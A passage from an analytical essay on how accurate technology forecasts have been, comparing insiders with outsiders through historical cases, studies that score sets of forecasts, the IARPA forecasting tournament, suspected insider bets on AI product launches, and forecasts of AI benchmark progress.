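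This reply works well for chess and nanotechnology. It is weaker for driverless cars, because Google's car worked on the streets of Austin, and for ZETA, because Cockcroft believed he had the result. It also becomes empty if its defenders decide afterwards that everyone who was wrong had no real result. The standard for a real result has to be set before looking at the outcome, as with Wilbur Wright's fifty years. A reasonable standard is that the project has done the thing in question more than once, and that someone with no stake in its success has checked. The Wrights' 1905 flights pass because *Scientific American* wrote to the witnesses. T-3 also passes, but ZETA fails. Google's 2015 ride was evidence that a car could drive itself on quiet streets, but not that a taxi service could work across whole cities.

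If we accept the reply, we can say that insiders know what they have achieved, but not that this makes them good at predicting what they will achieve next. Chanute and Wilbur Wright both knew what the Wrights' machine could do but misjudged what would follow.

An independently checked prototype can raise an outsider's estimate much more than an insider's promise can. Suppose, with invented figures, that a technology has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. Insiders promise it within ten years in 80 of 100 cases where it does arrive by then and in 60 of 100 where it doesn't. Hearing the promise multiplies the odds by 80/60, which raises the chance from 10% to only 13%. A checked prototype exists at the start in 50 of 100 cases where the technology arrives within ten years and in 1 of 100 where it doesn't. Learning of the prototype alone multiplies the odds by 50, which raises the chance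 from 10% to about 85%.

An outsider should therefore give heavy weight to a checked result and little to an insider's date, especially one ten or twenty years off. A date a few months away deserves more weight, because it is closer to a report of work already done. Rumours of a secret success are harder to judge, because nobody outside can check them. In November 1957 a spokesman for Britain's Atomic Energy Authority said the indications were that fusion had been achieved. Outsiders who took this to be leaked inside information were right, but the information was false.

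## Studies that scored whole sets of technology forecasts

Single cases such as Newcomb's and Cockcroft's cannot show how often forecasts fail. Since the 1970s, several researchers have collected large sets of old forecasts, including dull and correct ones, and scored each set by a single rule. They found success rates from under 10% to about 80%, and much of the variation comes from differences in what they counted as correct.

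### American forecasts from 1890 to 1940

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is the oldest of these studies and the most directly relevant to confident denials. Wise compared what Americans had predicted about new technology and its effects over those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half of the predictions succeeded, even though he gave credit for those still in the process of coming true.

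Some of the forecasters predicted that things would stay as they were. Wise found no significant difference in accuracy between these predictions and predictions of change. If Clarke's law about scientists who call things possible or impossible held for forecasts in general, the predictions of change should have done far better. But the result doesn't favour the sceptics either. If fewer than half of all the predictions succeeded and the two kinds did about equally well, a published forecast of no change probably failed at least as often as it held, and 90% confidence in such forecasts would have been far too high.

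That failure rate does not carry straight over to a claim such as "not within twenty years", because a deadline makes a large difference. An open-ended forecast of no change gets harder to fulfil with every year that passes before somebody scores it, and Wise published 36 to 86 years after the forecasts. If a technology has a chance h of arriving in any one year, the chance that it has still not arrived after t years is

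(1 − h)ᵗ

If h is 2%, a sceptical forecast has a 67% chance of still being right after 20 years, 36% after 50 and 20% after 80. A study that scored such forecasts after 20 years could therefore find most of them right, while a historian who checked the same forecasts after 80 years could find most of them wrong. Undated predictions of change are more likely to have come true the later they are scored.

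The forecasts also had to be published. Few people publish a prediction that nobody will build a matter transmitter, but several dismissed flying machines in print while others were trying to build them. Published predictions that a technology will never be built probably tend to be about technologies that somebody is seriously working on, and those arrive more often than imaginable technologies in general.

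A finding of no significant difference also doesn't show that two kinds of prediction are equally accurate. With 100 predictions of each kind and success rates near 45%, the gap would have to exceed about 14 percentage points to be significant on the usual test, so a modest advantage for either kind could be missed.

Wise found that predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Chanute's doubts about the uses of aeroplanes fit this pattern, and so do the GCHQ mathematicians' doubts about their own encryption method.

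### Whether experts did better

Among Wise's forecasters, accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical knowledge and unrelated to expertise in the particular field. This agrees with Yudkowsky's claim that a specialist's sense of how hard a technology is to develop is a poor guide to when it will arrive. It isn't a reason to prefer lay enthusiasts, though, because forecasters seemed about equally accurate. It also doesn't show whether insiders do better.

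A later study, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), seemed to find the same thing for AI. It used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s. Ninety-five of them gave a timeline for a machine with human-level abilities, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these to a single median date. The most common prediction was that such a machine was 15 to 25 years away. They reported that the experts' dates contradicted one another and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed.

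The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, reported in 2016 that the published data did not record whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each forecaster arrived at the date, whose possible answers included "expert authority" and "non-expert authority", and they agreed that they had made an error. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, people working specifically on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. Optimists may be more likely to choose such work, or the people doing it may have known something the others didn't.

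The study measured how much the forecasts disagreed. Even without the mistake, it could not have measured their accuracy. In 2012 nobody had built a machine with human-level abilities, so every forecast had either failed or not yet come due. The disagreement is still informative, because when dates are scattered over many decades, most of them must be wrong whatever happens later.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

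In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight judges grade the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the procedure. Each judge independently marked every forecast on a scale from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that left the judge wondering what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard.

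About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. Albright suggested that trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, may have made computing easier to predict.

The best-rated forecasts included business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers, all of which extended something that already worked in 1967. Two of the four worst concerned human hibernation, which nobody had demonstrated. The forecast that nuclear explosives would be used for excavation and mining was also among the worst, even though American engineers had already blasted a very large crater in the Nevada desert to show that it could be done.

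Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. They also wrote that the book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future, so a defender could argue that they never meant the list as forecasts. Muehlhauser accepted the 90 to 95% figure because of a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means chances between one in six and five in six. They must therefore have considered the innovations on the main list more than 83% likely.

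A forecaster who gave each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance would have had a Brier score of

(45 × 0.1² + 55 × 0.9²)/100 = 0.45

Giving every forecast a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. Kahn and Wiener were therefore much too confident. They expected too many technologies to arrive, which is the opposite of Newcomb's error.

The 45% figure is rather uncertain, because the judges differed greatly over how many of the innovations had occurred, and some entries, such as one about new techniques for keeping fit, could be read in many ways. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same innovations were. Without that comparison, as Muehlhauser points out, it is hard to say whether 45 out of 100 was a good result.

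### Dates missed in both directions

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared predicted dates with actual ones. Forecasters overestimated how long an event would take about as often as they underestimated it. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. But a larger number of the events that experts predicted eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

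One member of the team later led a follow-up, described in Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. It covered forecasts of ten years or more, from sources such as the United Nations, NASA and Kahn and Wiener's book, and only some of them concerned technology. Mullins put the size of the earlier sample at 300 forecasts. For the new one she counted a forecast as a success if

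|actual date − predicted date| ≤ 0.3 × length of the forecast

A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, counted as a success only if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 of 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded. The rate was 37% for technology alone and 38% for the 32 forecasts checked from Kahn and Wiener. Forecasters predicted dates that were too early about as often as dates that were too late.

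This symmetry covers only events that happened, because no one can say how many years a forecast was out until the event occurs. Suppose the dates of 100 forecasts have all passed, and 25 of the events came early, 25 came late and 50 have not happened. Early and late errors are equally common among the 50 events that happened, but 75 of the 100 forecasts put the event too soon. The finding of Fye and colleagues is therefore compatible with a strong general bias towards optimism. It does show that when a predicted technology arrives, it is often ahead of schedule, so an outsider shouldn't treat a published date as the earliest one possible.

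Mullins found that forecasts obtained by asking experts succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 48% for quantitative trends. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one report, published by RAND in 1964, so the low success rate may be due to that report rather than to the method. Some of its forecasts were very odd. One was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the American army had introduced the bazooka in 1942. The researchers who scored the forecasts assumed they had misunderstood this one.

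Mullins began with 761 forecasts that looked precise enough to assess, but her team could determine the outcomes of only 57% of them, and 41% of those required at least moderate interpretation. A forecast that an event will occur can also come true without the technology becoming important. By Mullins's definitions, a prediction that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because somebody had built one, but a prediction that they would be common did not.

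According to Mullins, every forecasting method did better than an uninformed guess. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, writes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he did not find that comparison convincing. We can calculate how often a random guesser would be right on a question with two possible answers, but there is no such figure for an open question like when satellites will relay data at gigabit rates. He also complains that forecasters rarely said how sure they were, so nobody can check their calibration.

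### Partial credit

In the most favourable of these studies, *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) asked experts to assess forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. The average accuracy was 0.76. Accuracy differed sharply between forecasts about acquiring and processing information and forecasts about physical effects. In a later summary, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) put accuracy at 76% or better, depending on how one defines an accurate forecast.

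If judges can award partial credit, an average accuracy of 0.76 could mean that each forecast was about three-quarters right, rather than that 76% of them came true. Weapons also take a long time to develop, so a well-informed writer in 1995 could describe for 2020 something that engineers were already working on. Kott and Perconti had both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, and they recommend such forecasts for managing research. This doesn't make their result wrong, but it is a reason to have a second team assess the forecasts.

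Paul Crabtree reviewed H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* and found that about 80% of its dozens of predictions were at least partly right, according to a summary in the Wilson Quarterly, *A Solid B+ for Prediction*.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and the software engineer Dan Luu disagreed about how much weight to give partial successes. To find out whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future, Karnofsky asked a small firm, Arb Research, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the leading science-fiction writers of their time, not for their accuracy. Arb gathered about a third of their non-fiction and hired people to grade hundreds of predictions, most of which looked at least thirty years ahead. Among the most strictly selected predictions, Asimov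 and Clarke got about half right, and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky called the three writers' combined record mediocre but not hopeless, and thought that forecasters who worked harder at the task could be worth taking seriously.

Luu reached a much harsher verdict on a different group. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, Patrick Dixon 10% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Several others had been too vague to grade. Karnofsky had described Kurzweil's record as somewhere between mediocre and fine, based on two earlier assessments whose graders marked each prediction true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Karnofsky counted the true and weakly true predictions together and compared them with the false and weakly false ones. Luu objected that any prediction rated less than true is false when read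 as written.

The choice matters a great deal. Imagine that graders mark 100 predictions as follows:

| Grade | Number of predictions |
|---|---|
| True | 20 |
| Weakly true | 20 |
| Undecidable | 10 |
| Weakly false | 15 |
| False | 35 |

Luu's rule gives a success rate of 20%, and Karnofsky's gives 44% (40 out of 90). A fan who counted everything not plainly false as a success would get 65%. Looser grading also raised the score of Steve Yegge, a programmer who published nine predictions about computing in 2004. Luu gave him 50% for the predictions as written, and between seven and eight out of nine if being right about the direction was enough.

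Kurzweil's record shows the widest gap between graders. An admirer counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct because they were off by only a year or two, for a total of 86%. Luu graded the same predictions, using the list the admirer had cited, and his figure was 7%.

Some grades in the Arb data were also debatable. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would arrive in much less than fifty years. The grader took him to mean travel for ordinary people and marked this wrong, but a reader objected that Sputnik flew eight years later. The context supports the grader, because Heinlein was describing old people who retire to the Moon. Someone who saw only the sentence about space travel would probably have agreed with the reader.

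Karnofsky's lenient rule suits his question, which was whether a general picture of the future is worth considering. An outsider's forecast that something will not happen before a given year needs the strict rule, because a first working demonstration either happens before then or doesn't. Luu's futurists scored low under the strict rule, which is evidence against confident promises. But almost all of those scores come from people who promised sweeping changes, so they are little evidence of how often confident denials fail and can't serve as a base rate for them.

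### Denials that somebody scored

Few researchers after Wise have scored predictions that something would not happen. Kahn and Wiener's own book contains a small sample. Besides their 100 likely innovations, they listed ten "radical possibilities", including antigravity and interstellar travel, and said they did not believe any would occur by 2000, or perhaps ever. They were right about all ten, compared with fewer than half of the innovations they had called likely.

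The economist Bryan Caplan has a longer record of this kind. He looks for people who hold strong and unlikely opinions and offers to bet against them. Luu reports that he had won all 23 bets that had come due. He narrowly won a 2008 bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 2020, as Britain left at the end of that month.

A perfect record on a small sample doesn't show that a forecaster's error rate is close to zero. The calculation used above for miles driven without a fatal crash also gives a rough upper limit on that rate. The limit is 26% for Kahn and Wiener's ten denials and 12% for Caplan's 23 bets. Both limits depend on the cases being independent, which they may not be.

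Kahn and Wiener's record and Caplan's both depend heavily on which predictions they chose to make. Kahn and Wiener picked things that nobody knew how to begin, and Caplan turns down bets he might lose. Wise's forecasters, whose predictions of no change seem to have failed about half the time or more, wrote when electricity, cars and aircraft were changing daily life. How often denials fail therefore depends on the reference class at least as much as on the forecasters. A denial of antigravity belongs with Kahn and Wiener's predictions, while a denial of a technology that several funded teams are pursuing is closer to Wise's sample, though its failure rate should be lower if it has a deadline.

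### Breakthroughs that the forecasters left out

A hit rate counts only the forecasts that were made, so a forecaster can score well by predicting the obvious and leaving out the inventions that matter most. In 1937 a US government committee published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a study directed by the sociologist William Ogburn. It listed television, plastics, synthetic rubber, air conditioning and the mechanical cotton picker among the inventions likely to have large effects, and all five did. But critics have long pointed out that it failed to foresee nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics and the jet engine, which were all in use by 1945.

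Inside information would have helped the committee with only some of these:

- Radar was a secret. British engineers had shown in 1935 that they could detect an aircraft by radio, and the American armed forces were running experiments of their own.
- The jet engine was partly public. Frank Whittle's British patent had been in print for several years, and his first engine ran in the spring of 1937.
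- Penicillin was public. Alexander Fleming had described it in a medical journal in 1929, but nobody had yet turned it into a drug.
- Nuclear fission was still undiscovered.

None of this shows that the committee was overconfident. It did not declare these things impossible, so they are omissions, like the X-rays in Clarke's list, rather than failed predictions.

AI Impacts studied surprises without using forecasts. It looked for abrupt jumps in measured technological trends, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic or the energy released by a given weight of explosive. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. In results published in 2020, covering 38 trends, it reported ten events that clearly produced a jump of more than a century, including the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. About a third of the trends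 contained at least one such jump.

That fraction is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that people suspected of jumping. Even so, anyone who simply extends a trend should allow for a break in it. Trend extrapolation did best in the study by Fye and colleagues, but it doesn't predict the rare events that make a trend irrelevant.

A jump in a trend is also different from a surprise. The George Washington Bridge is among the ten because its main span was nearly twice as long as any before it, but builders had worked on it in public view for four years before it opened in 1931. The Wrights' aeroplane surprised nearly everyone, but it isn't on the list. When it first flew, it was slow and carried one man a short distance, so it hardly changed any of the usual measures.

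### Comparing the studies

Few of these studies record who had inside information. Wise classified forecasters by expertise, Fye and colleagues by method, and Albright's panel looked only at the forecasts. Luu comes closest to recording it. He credits Yegge, who worked at Amazon and later Google, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s with deep knowledge and a steady supply of information from inside their companies. He recalls that after he joined Google in 2013, trends that had been hard to see from outside seemed fairly obvious. But he chose these forecasters because he remembered them as accurate. He also notes that Steve Ballmer, who had the same kind of access as Microsoft's earlier leaders, gave the iPhone "no chance" of a significant market share. Ballmer's inside information was about Microsoft, however, so he was an outsider when he made that forecast.

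The success rates in the table use different rules on different kinds of forecast, so they can't be averaged into a single base rate.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or in the process of being fulfilled | Under half; no-change predictions did about as well as the rest | Decades of delay before scoring, which hurts undated denials |
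| Albright | Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations for 2000 | Average mark of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45%; about 80% in computing and communication | Vague wording and nothing to compare the result with |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Whether the event occurred, and how close the date was | Dates missed early about as often as late | Events that never happened have no date error |
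| Mullins | 435 forecasts of ten years or more | Within 30% of the forecast period | 35%; 37% for technology | 43% of the assessable forecasts left unsettled |
| Kott and Perconti | 1990s forecasts of military technology for 2020 | Accuracy as assessed by experts | Average of 0.76 | An average can hide partial successes |
| Armstrong and Sotala | 95 timelines for human-level AI | None, since the event had not happened | Dates widely scattered, most often 15 to 25 years ahead | The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on an error |
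| Arb Research, for Karnofsky | Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | Graders' judgement | About 50%, 50% and 35% | Disputed readings of single predictions |
| Luu | Futurists on Wikipedia's list | True as written | 3% to 10% for the three with enough gradable predictions | One grader, and more accurate forecasters chosen from memory |

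## Tests of whether inside information improves forecasts

A direct test of the value of inside information would involve asking people with and without it the same questions and comparing their errors. The US intelligence agencies came close to running such a test in 2013 and 2014, though mostly on political questions.

### Volunteers and analysts on the same questions

In 2010 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, launched a prediction market on the agencies' classified network. People in a prediction market trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents for a $1 contract means the traders collectively put the chance at about 60%. The analysts traded for points instead of money, to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy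 Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports an estimate that about 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts on the market. Its funding ended in 2020.

IARPA also funded a forecasting tournament among five teams from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. The project recruited thousands of volunteers, who used public information and stated a probability for each question, a method known as a prediction poll. Some volunteers received about an hour of training in probability, and some worked in teams. Each year the project named its most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and grouped them together for the next year.

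In the tournament's third year, 139 of its questions also ran on the classified market. Seth Goldstein, the IARPA manager in charge, and his colleagues compared the results in an unpublished 2015 paper. The main figures appear in a review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022). The project's best method had an average error score of 0.15, about 35% lower than the classified market's 0.23.

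The tournament used Brier's original scale, which adds the squared error on "no" to the squared error on "yes" and so doubles the usual score for a two-way question. On this scale, a well-calibrated forecaster who always gives the favoured answer a probability q has an expected score of

2q(1 − q)

If Goldstein's figures use the tournament's scale, as seems likely, a score of 0.15 corresponds to being right about 92% of the time, and 0.23 to about 87%.

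### How the 30% claim spread

Most people know the comparison through a stronger claim, that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by 30%. In a Washington Post column on 1 November 2013, David Ignatius cited a participant in the project who said the top forecasters had performed "about 30 percent better" than the average for analysts who could read intercepts.

Ignatius can't have taken this from the finished comparison, because fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when he wrote. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler work at Good Judgment, the company that continues the project's work. They wonder whether he saw the previous year's results, but say they don't know.

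Later writers cited Goldstein's paper as showing that superforecasters had outperformed analysts. Mellers and colleagues put the margin at roughly 30% in 2017, and Karvetski put it at over 30% in *Superforecasters*, a 2021 Good Judgment white paper. But Goldstein had not tested superforecasters separately. The winning forecasts drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters. A reader pointed this out when Arb's review appeared in March 2022, and Good Judgment confirmed it the following week.

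Tetlock had described the result more carefully, saying that the Good Judgment Project as a whole had beaten the classified market by "25 or 30 percent" (quoted in Kokotajlo, 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*).

### Better information or a better way of combining forecasts

The project's winning method, a formula called All Surveys Logit, averaged the latest forecasts from selected volunteers, giving more weight to volunteers with better past accuracy, more expertise and more promising psychological test results. It then moved the average closer to 0 or 1.

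This last step, known as extremizing, makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose two people start at even odds, and each learns a separate, independent fact that raises the probability to 70%. Their average is 70%, which is too cautious because it reflects the strength of only one fact. Someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds, getting (7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9, or about 84%.

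technicalities and colleagues think that this formula explains part of the gap, and two of Goldstein's other results support them. The project also ran a prediction market for volunteers, and it did about as well as the classified market. A plain average of volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the classified market. People with public information therefore won, drew or lost depending on how the researchers combined their opinions.

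Goldstein's team picked All Surveys Logit after comparing the results of many methods, which makes it look slightly more accurate than it is. They replied that several other methods came within 2% of it, so this selection effect can explain very little of the 35% gap.

The scoring rule may also have favoured the volunteers. It averaged each question's daily scores before averaging across questions. Suppose a question asks whether something will happen within 100 days. The first day's forecast makes up the whole score if the event happens after one day, but only 1% of the score if it never happens. Forecasters could therefore gain by exaggerating the chance of an early event. The project rewarded its poll volunteers under this rule, while both markets used a different one.

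The classified market also had few active traders. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, put the number of regular participants at several hundred. A market corrects a bad price only when someone trades against it. Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a white paper on government forecasting, commented on Arb's review that classified markets will always have this problem because so few people are allowed to join.

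The comparison between the two markets is the most informative about access to classified information, since both groups were trading. If that information had helped much on these questions, the analysts should have beaten the volunteers, and they did not. But the two groups differed in other ways. The volunteers had signed up to forecast, and according to one commenter they received $150 gift cards for a year's work. Ruhl pointed out that an analyst who specialized in the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Such an analyst would have been an outsider on that question despite having access to secrets. Much of the data is still classified, so independent researchers can't check how often this happened.

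In their reply, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that nobody has compared individual superforecasters with individual analysts. They add that superforecasters had their own market in the tournament's fourth year, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the All Surveys Logit formula. Since that formula had beaten the classified market by 34.7% a year earlier, a superforecaster market might have beaten it too. This argument combines results from different years and questions, and a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real.

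The reply does weaken the idea that markets are simply a poor format. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) likewise found that elite crowds' advantage over ordinary ones was much larger than the difference between markets and polls. The obvious experiment, still missing, is to select the most accurate analysts, let them use their classified information, and combine their forecasts with the project's formula.

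Stastny and Lehner compared the classified prediction market with ordinary intelligence reports and found the market more accurate. The reports rarely stated probabilities, so five analysts who had not written them estimated the probabilities they implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market...*, objected that these analysts may have supplied their own opinions. Their average error on the reports ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 and was almost perfectly correlated with the error of their personal forecasts. Even if the finding is right, both the market's forecasters and the report writers had classified access, so it concerns ways of expressing and combining judgements rather than the value of inside information.

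### How a less informed forecaster can win

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that explains how people who know less can forecast better. The model divides forecasting into three components. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the variation in a forecaster's probabilities that follows the outcome. Noise is the variation unrelated to the outcome.

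They illustrate these with an example in which forecasters give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. Ann knows only the base rate, 25%, and always gives that. Ben sees the first toss, so he says 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Carl is told the results of the first toss and an unrelated toss, and believes that these are the two that count. He says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise.

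For one probability per question, the expected Brier score works out as

B = v − I + N + b²

where v is the variance of the outcome (here 0.1875), I the information, N the noise and b the bias, meaning the average forecast minus the base rate. None of the three is biased:

| Forecaster | Information | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, who sees neither toss | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Ben, who sees one relevant toss | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.125 |
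| Carl, who sees one relevant and one irrelevant toss | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Carl knows more than Ann but forecasts worse because he treats an irrelevant fact as relevant. An analyst with secret reports can make the same mistake, as CIA analysts did when evidence of heavy water misled them about the Soviet bomb. Experiments have also found that people give information more weight when they are told it is secret.

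Averaging can correct much of this. If many people like Carl each saw the same relevant toss but a different irrelevant one, about half of them would forecast 100% if the first toss was heads, and none would if it was tails. Their average would be close to Ben's forecast, and its score would be about half of any one person's. If they all saw the same irrelevant toss, averaging would not help. Analysts who all read the same misleading report have this problem, however many of them there are.

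When Satopää and colleagues applied the full model to the tournament, they found that training, teamwork and the selection of superforecasters all helped mainly by reducing noise. Even the training meant to correct bias worked mostly this way. A companion paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, whereas prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information. These results make it plausible that the volunteers won through lower noise despite having less information, but they don't prove it, because the data came from the volunteers and did not include the classified market.

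### Questions the tournament could not ask

Most of the tournament's questions were about political events more than a month but less than a year away. One was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anybody in 2013. The organizers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast was between 10% and 90%. They could hardly have asked thousands of volunteers about a hidden breakthrough without revealing that it might exist.

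The comparison therefore left out the questions on which secret information should matter most. If someone had asked in December 1973 whether a practical method of public-key encryption existed, Clifford Cocks's colleagues at GCHQ could have answered yes with near certainty. Outsiders could not have learned this by combining their opinions, whatever formula they used. The tournament also does not show how well anyone forecasts technology decades ahead. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did ask for forecasts that far ahead, but it compared superforecasters with subject experts, who were not necessarily insiders.

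### Suspicious bets on AI launches

Public prediction markets now offer bets on when AI companies will release products. An employee who knows the release date has the inside information needed to answer that question.

In February 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. A spokesperson said company policy forbids this, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't identify the employee or the trades, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the bets were.

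Polymarket records trades on a public ledger under pseudonymous addresses called wallets. The data firm Unusual Whales searched the ledger and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. The firm's criteria included the account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. Some of the bets were on the release dates of the video generator Sora and the language model GPT-5.

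Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes 13 new wallets that were opened within 40 hours of the unveiling of OpenAI's web browser and used to bet a total of $309,486 on its launch date. Another new wallet was used to bet on the return of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, after the board removed him in November 2023. It made more than $16,000 and was then inactive, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, and four accounts made over $13,000 between them by betting that the company would release a new model by the 13th, as The Information reported.

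These trades are only suspected to be the work of insiders. Thirteen wallets may belong to one person, who may have followed a rumour or noticed a public hint. Some accounts also win by luck. If 300 new accounts each bet on a different event at a fair price of 20 cents, about 60 will win, and anyone who looks only at the winners will see 60 perfect records. Insiders who bet on a launch that was delayed may never attract attention, so the flagged trades can't show how often insiders are right.

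The evidence is firmer in a case outside AI. According to Fortune (2026), the prediction market Kalshi found that a user who had traded about $4,000 with "near-perfect" success on markets about the YouTube star MrBeast was a video editor at MrBeast's company. The editor probably knew what was in upcoming videos. Kalshi fined him $20,000 and suspended him for two years.

Public prices may not reflect secret information until very late. *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading* (Roberts, 2026) describes a $32,000 bet that Nicolás Maduro would soon lose power in Venezuela, placed hours before American forces captured him. The bet paid $400,000, so other traders were selling at odds of roughly 8%. The bettor may have been informed or lucky, but the other traders plainly did not expect his capture that day.

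### Near dates and distant ones

Yudkowsky's explanation of Fermi implied that insiders should have their largest advantage shortly before a technology arrives. The suspected insider trades fit this, since they were made hours or days before a launch. But they are poor evidence about breakthroughs, because the product already existed and the company could choose the date. The MrBeast editor likewise only needed to know what was in a finished video. The intelligence analysts, by contrast, had to predict what foreign governments would do months later, and secret reports could not include decisions those governments had not yet made.

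The value of access also depends on what the insider has learned. In an invented example, a technology has a 5% chance of arriving in any one year, and members of the only project working on it can tell with near certainty whether it will arrive in the next six months. Outsiders put the chance for those six months at about 2.5%, while members put it at almost 0% or almost 100%. Members who learn that it won't arrive in that time lower their estimate for the next twenty years only from 64% to 63%, but those who learn that it is about to work raise theirs to almost 100%.

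Knowing that a project has succeeded therefore helps with forecasts over any period, but knowing that nothing is ready loses most of its value for forecasts more than a year or so ahead. An insider who says "not this year" deserves more trust than an outsider who says the same, if no rival project is ahead. When both say "not for twenty years", the insider's access adds very little.

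## Forecasts of AI progress from inside and outside the laboratories

Over the past decade, outsiders have made many dated, numerical forecasts about AI, and enough have come due to be worth scoring. A few companies have inside information about what comes next. The failed AI forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s were mostly optimistic. Since 2021, outside forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests, while the heads of AI laboratories have often named dates that were too early.

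### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast developments in AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and biology. They worked alone first and then in teams. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

Two posts written with the institute give different counts of the tournament's participants. Williams reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while Hadshar reverses the two numbers. Williams's count is the correct one, because the tables in Hadshar's post record answers from 88 superforecasters.

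Few if any of the experts were insiders. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director describes the experts as people who publish in their field, or who work in industry and have a strong record of studying the field's hardest questions. Only about 30 were AI experts, and access to unreleased models was not one of the institute's selection criteria.

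The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Three of the results were on benchmarks. MATH contains problems from school mathematics contests, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The fourth result was reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025.

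| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

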